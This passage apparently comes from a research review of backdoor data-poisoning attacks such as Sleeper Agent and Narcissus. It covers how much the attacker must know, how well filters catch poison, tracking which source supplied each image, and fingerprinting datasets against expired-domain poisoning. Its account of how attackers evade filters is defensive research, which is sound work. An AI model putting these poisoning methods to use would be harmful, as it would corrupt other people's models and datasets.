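The researchers conclude that triggers optimised on one network lose their special properties when the victim trains another network from new random weights. This happened even when the attacker knew the architecture. But the optimisation was short, with ten passes through the data and three steps for each adjustment of a trigger, whereas Sleeper Agent adjusts its images over 250 steps. An attacker who optimised for longer and also simulated the random variation between training runs might do better.

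### Whether the attacker's ignorance helps the defender

None of these studies tests a defence against two versions of the same attack that differ only in what the attacker knows about the model or the data. Most measurements of how this knowledge affects an attack's success come from undefended models. For example, Sleeper Agent's success rate fell by more than half when its single substitute model had a different architecture from the victim's. Narcissus's fell much less, so defenders cannot rely on keeping the model secret to stop an attack.

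In the Narcissus tests, the backdoor survived several defences even though the attacker had images from only one class. The attacker had to know about the frequency filter to weaken it, but did not need any more of the victim's data.

Access to the whole dataset may still help an attacker evade a defence. In tests by He and colleagues, a substitute model trained on all the clean data helped the attacker choose images that were harder to filter. An attacker without that access might choose worse images, but the experiment did not measure this.

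An attacker with narrow data may also have to use more poison or a stronger trigger, either of which could make the attack easier to detect. Attacks that work with very little poison are harder to detect. For example, anti-backdoor learning needs enough poisoned images with unusually low loss, and 25 Narcissus images did not provide them.

### Tracking where the data came from

An attacker with partial write access controls only some data sources, so defenders benefit from recording which source supplied each example. If a filter finds a few poisoned images from one source, the defender can remove everything from that source, including poison the filter missed.

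Suppose 20 suppliers each provide 2,500 photographs, and one of them has added the smooth Narcissus trigger to 400. The detection figures in *Narcissus* are consistent with a filter that catches 59 percent of such images and wrongly flags about 3.3 percent of clean ones. Such a filter would flag about 83 photographs from each honest supplier and 306 from the dishonest one. Removing all of the dishonest supplier's data would eliminate every poisoned photograph and shrink the collection by 5 percent, whereas deleting only the flagged photographs would leave 164 poisoned ones.

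The benefit in this calculation is possible but has not been measured. Honest suppliers whose photographs contain a lot of fine texture might also stand out. A dishonest supplier could spread the poison across several accounts, so the defender would also need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

Dataset maintainers can also protect images after collection by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, which lets users reject any file that has since changed. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets by buying expired domains and replacing the images hosted there. Fingerprints would stop this attack, but they would not detect an image that was poisoned before the maintainers computed its fingerprint.

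Tracing data to its sources also doesn't help much when each source supplies very little. An attacker could put one poisoned document on each of 250 websites, leaving the defender no larger group from any one site to remove.
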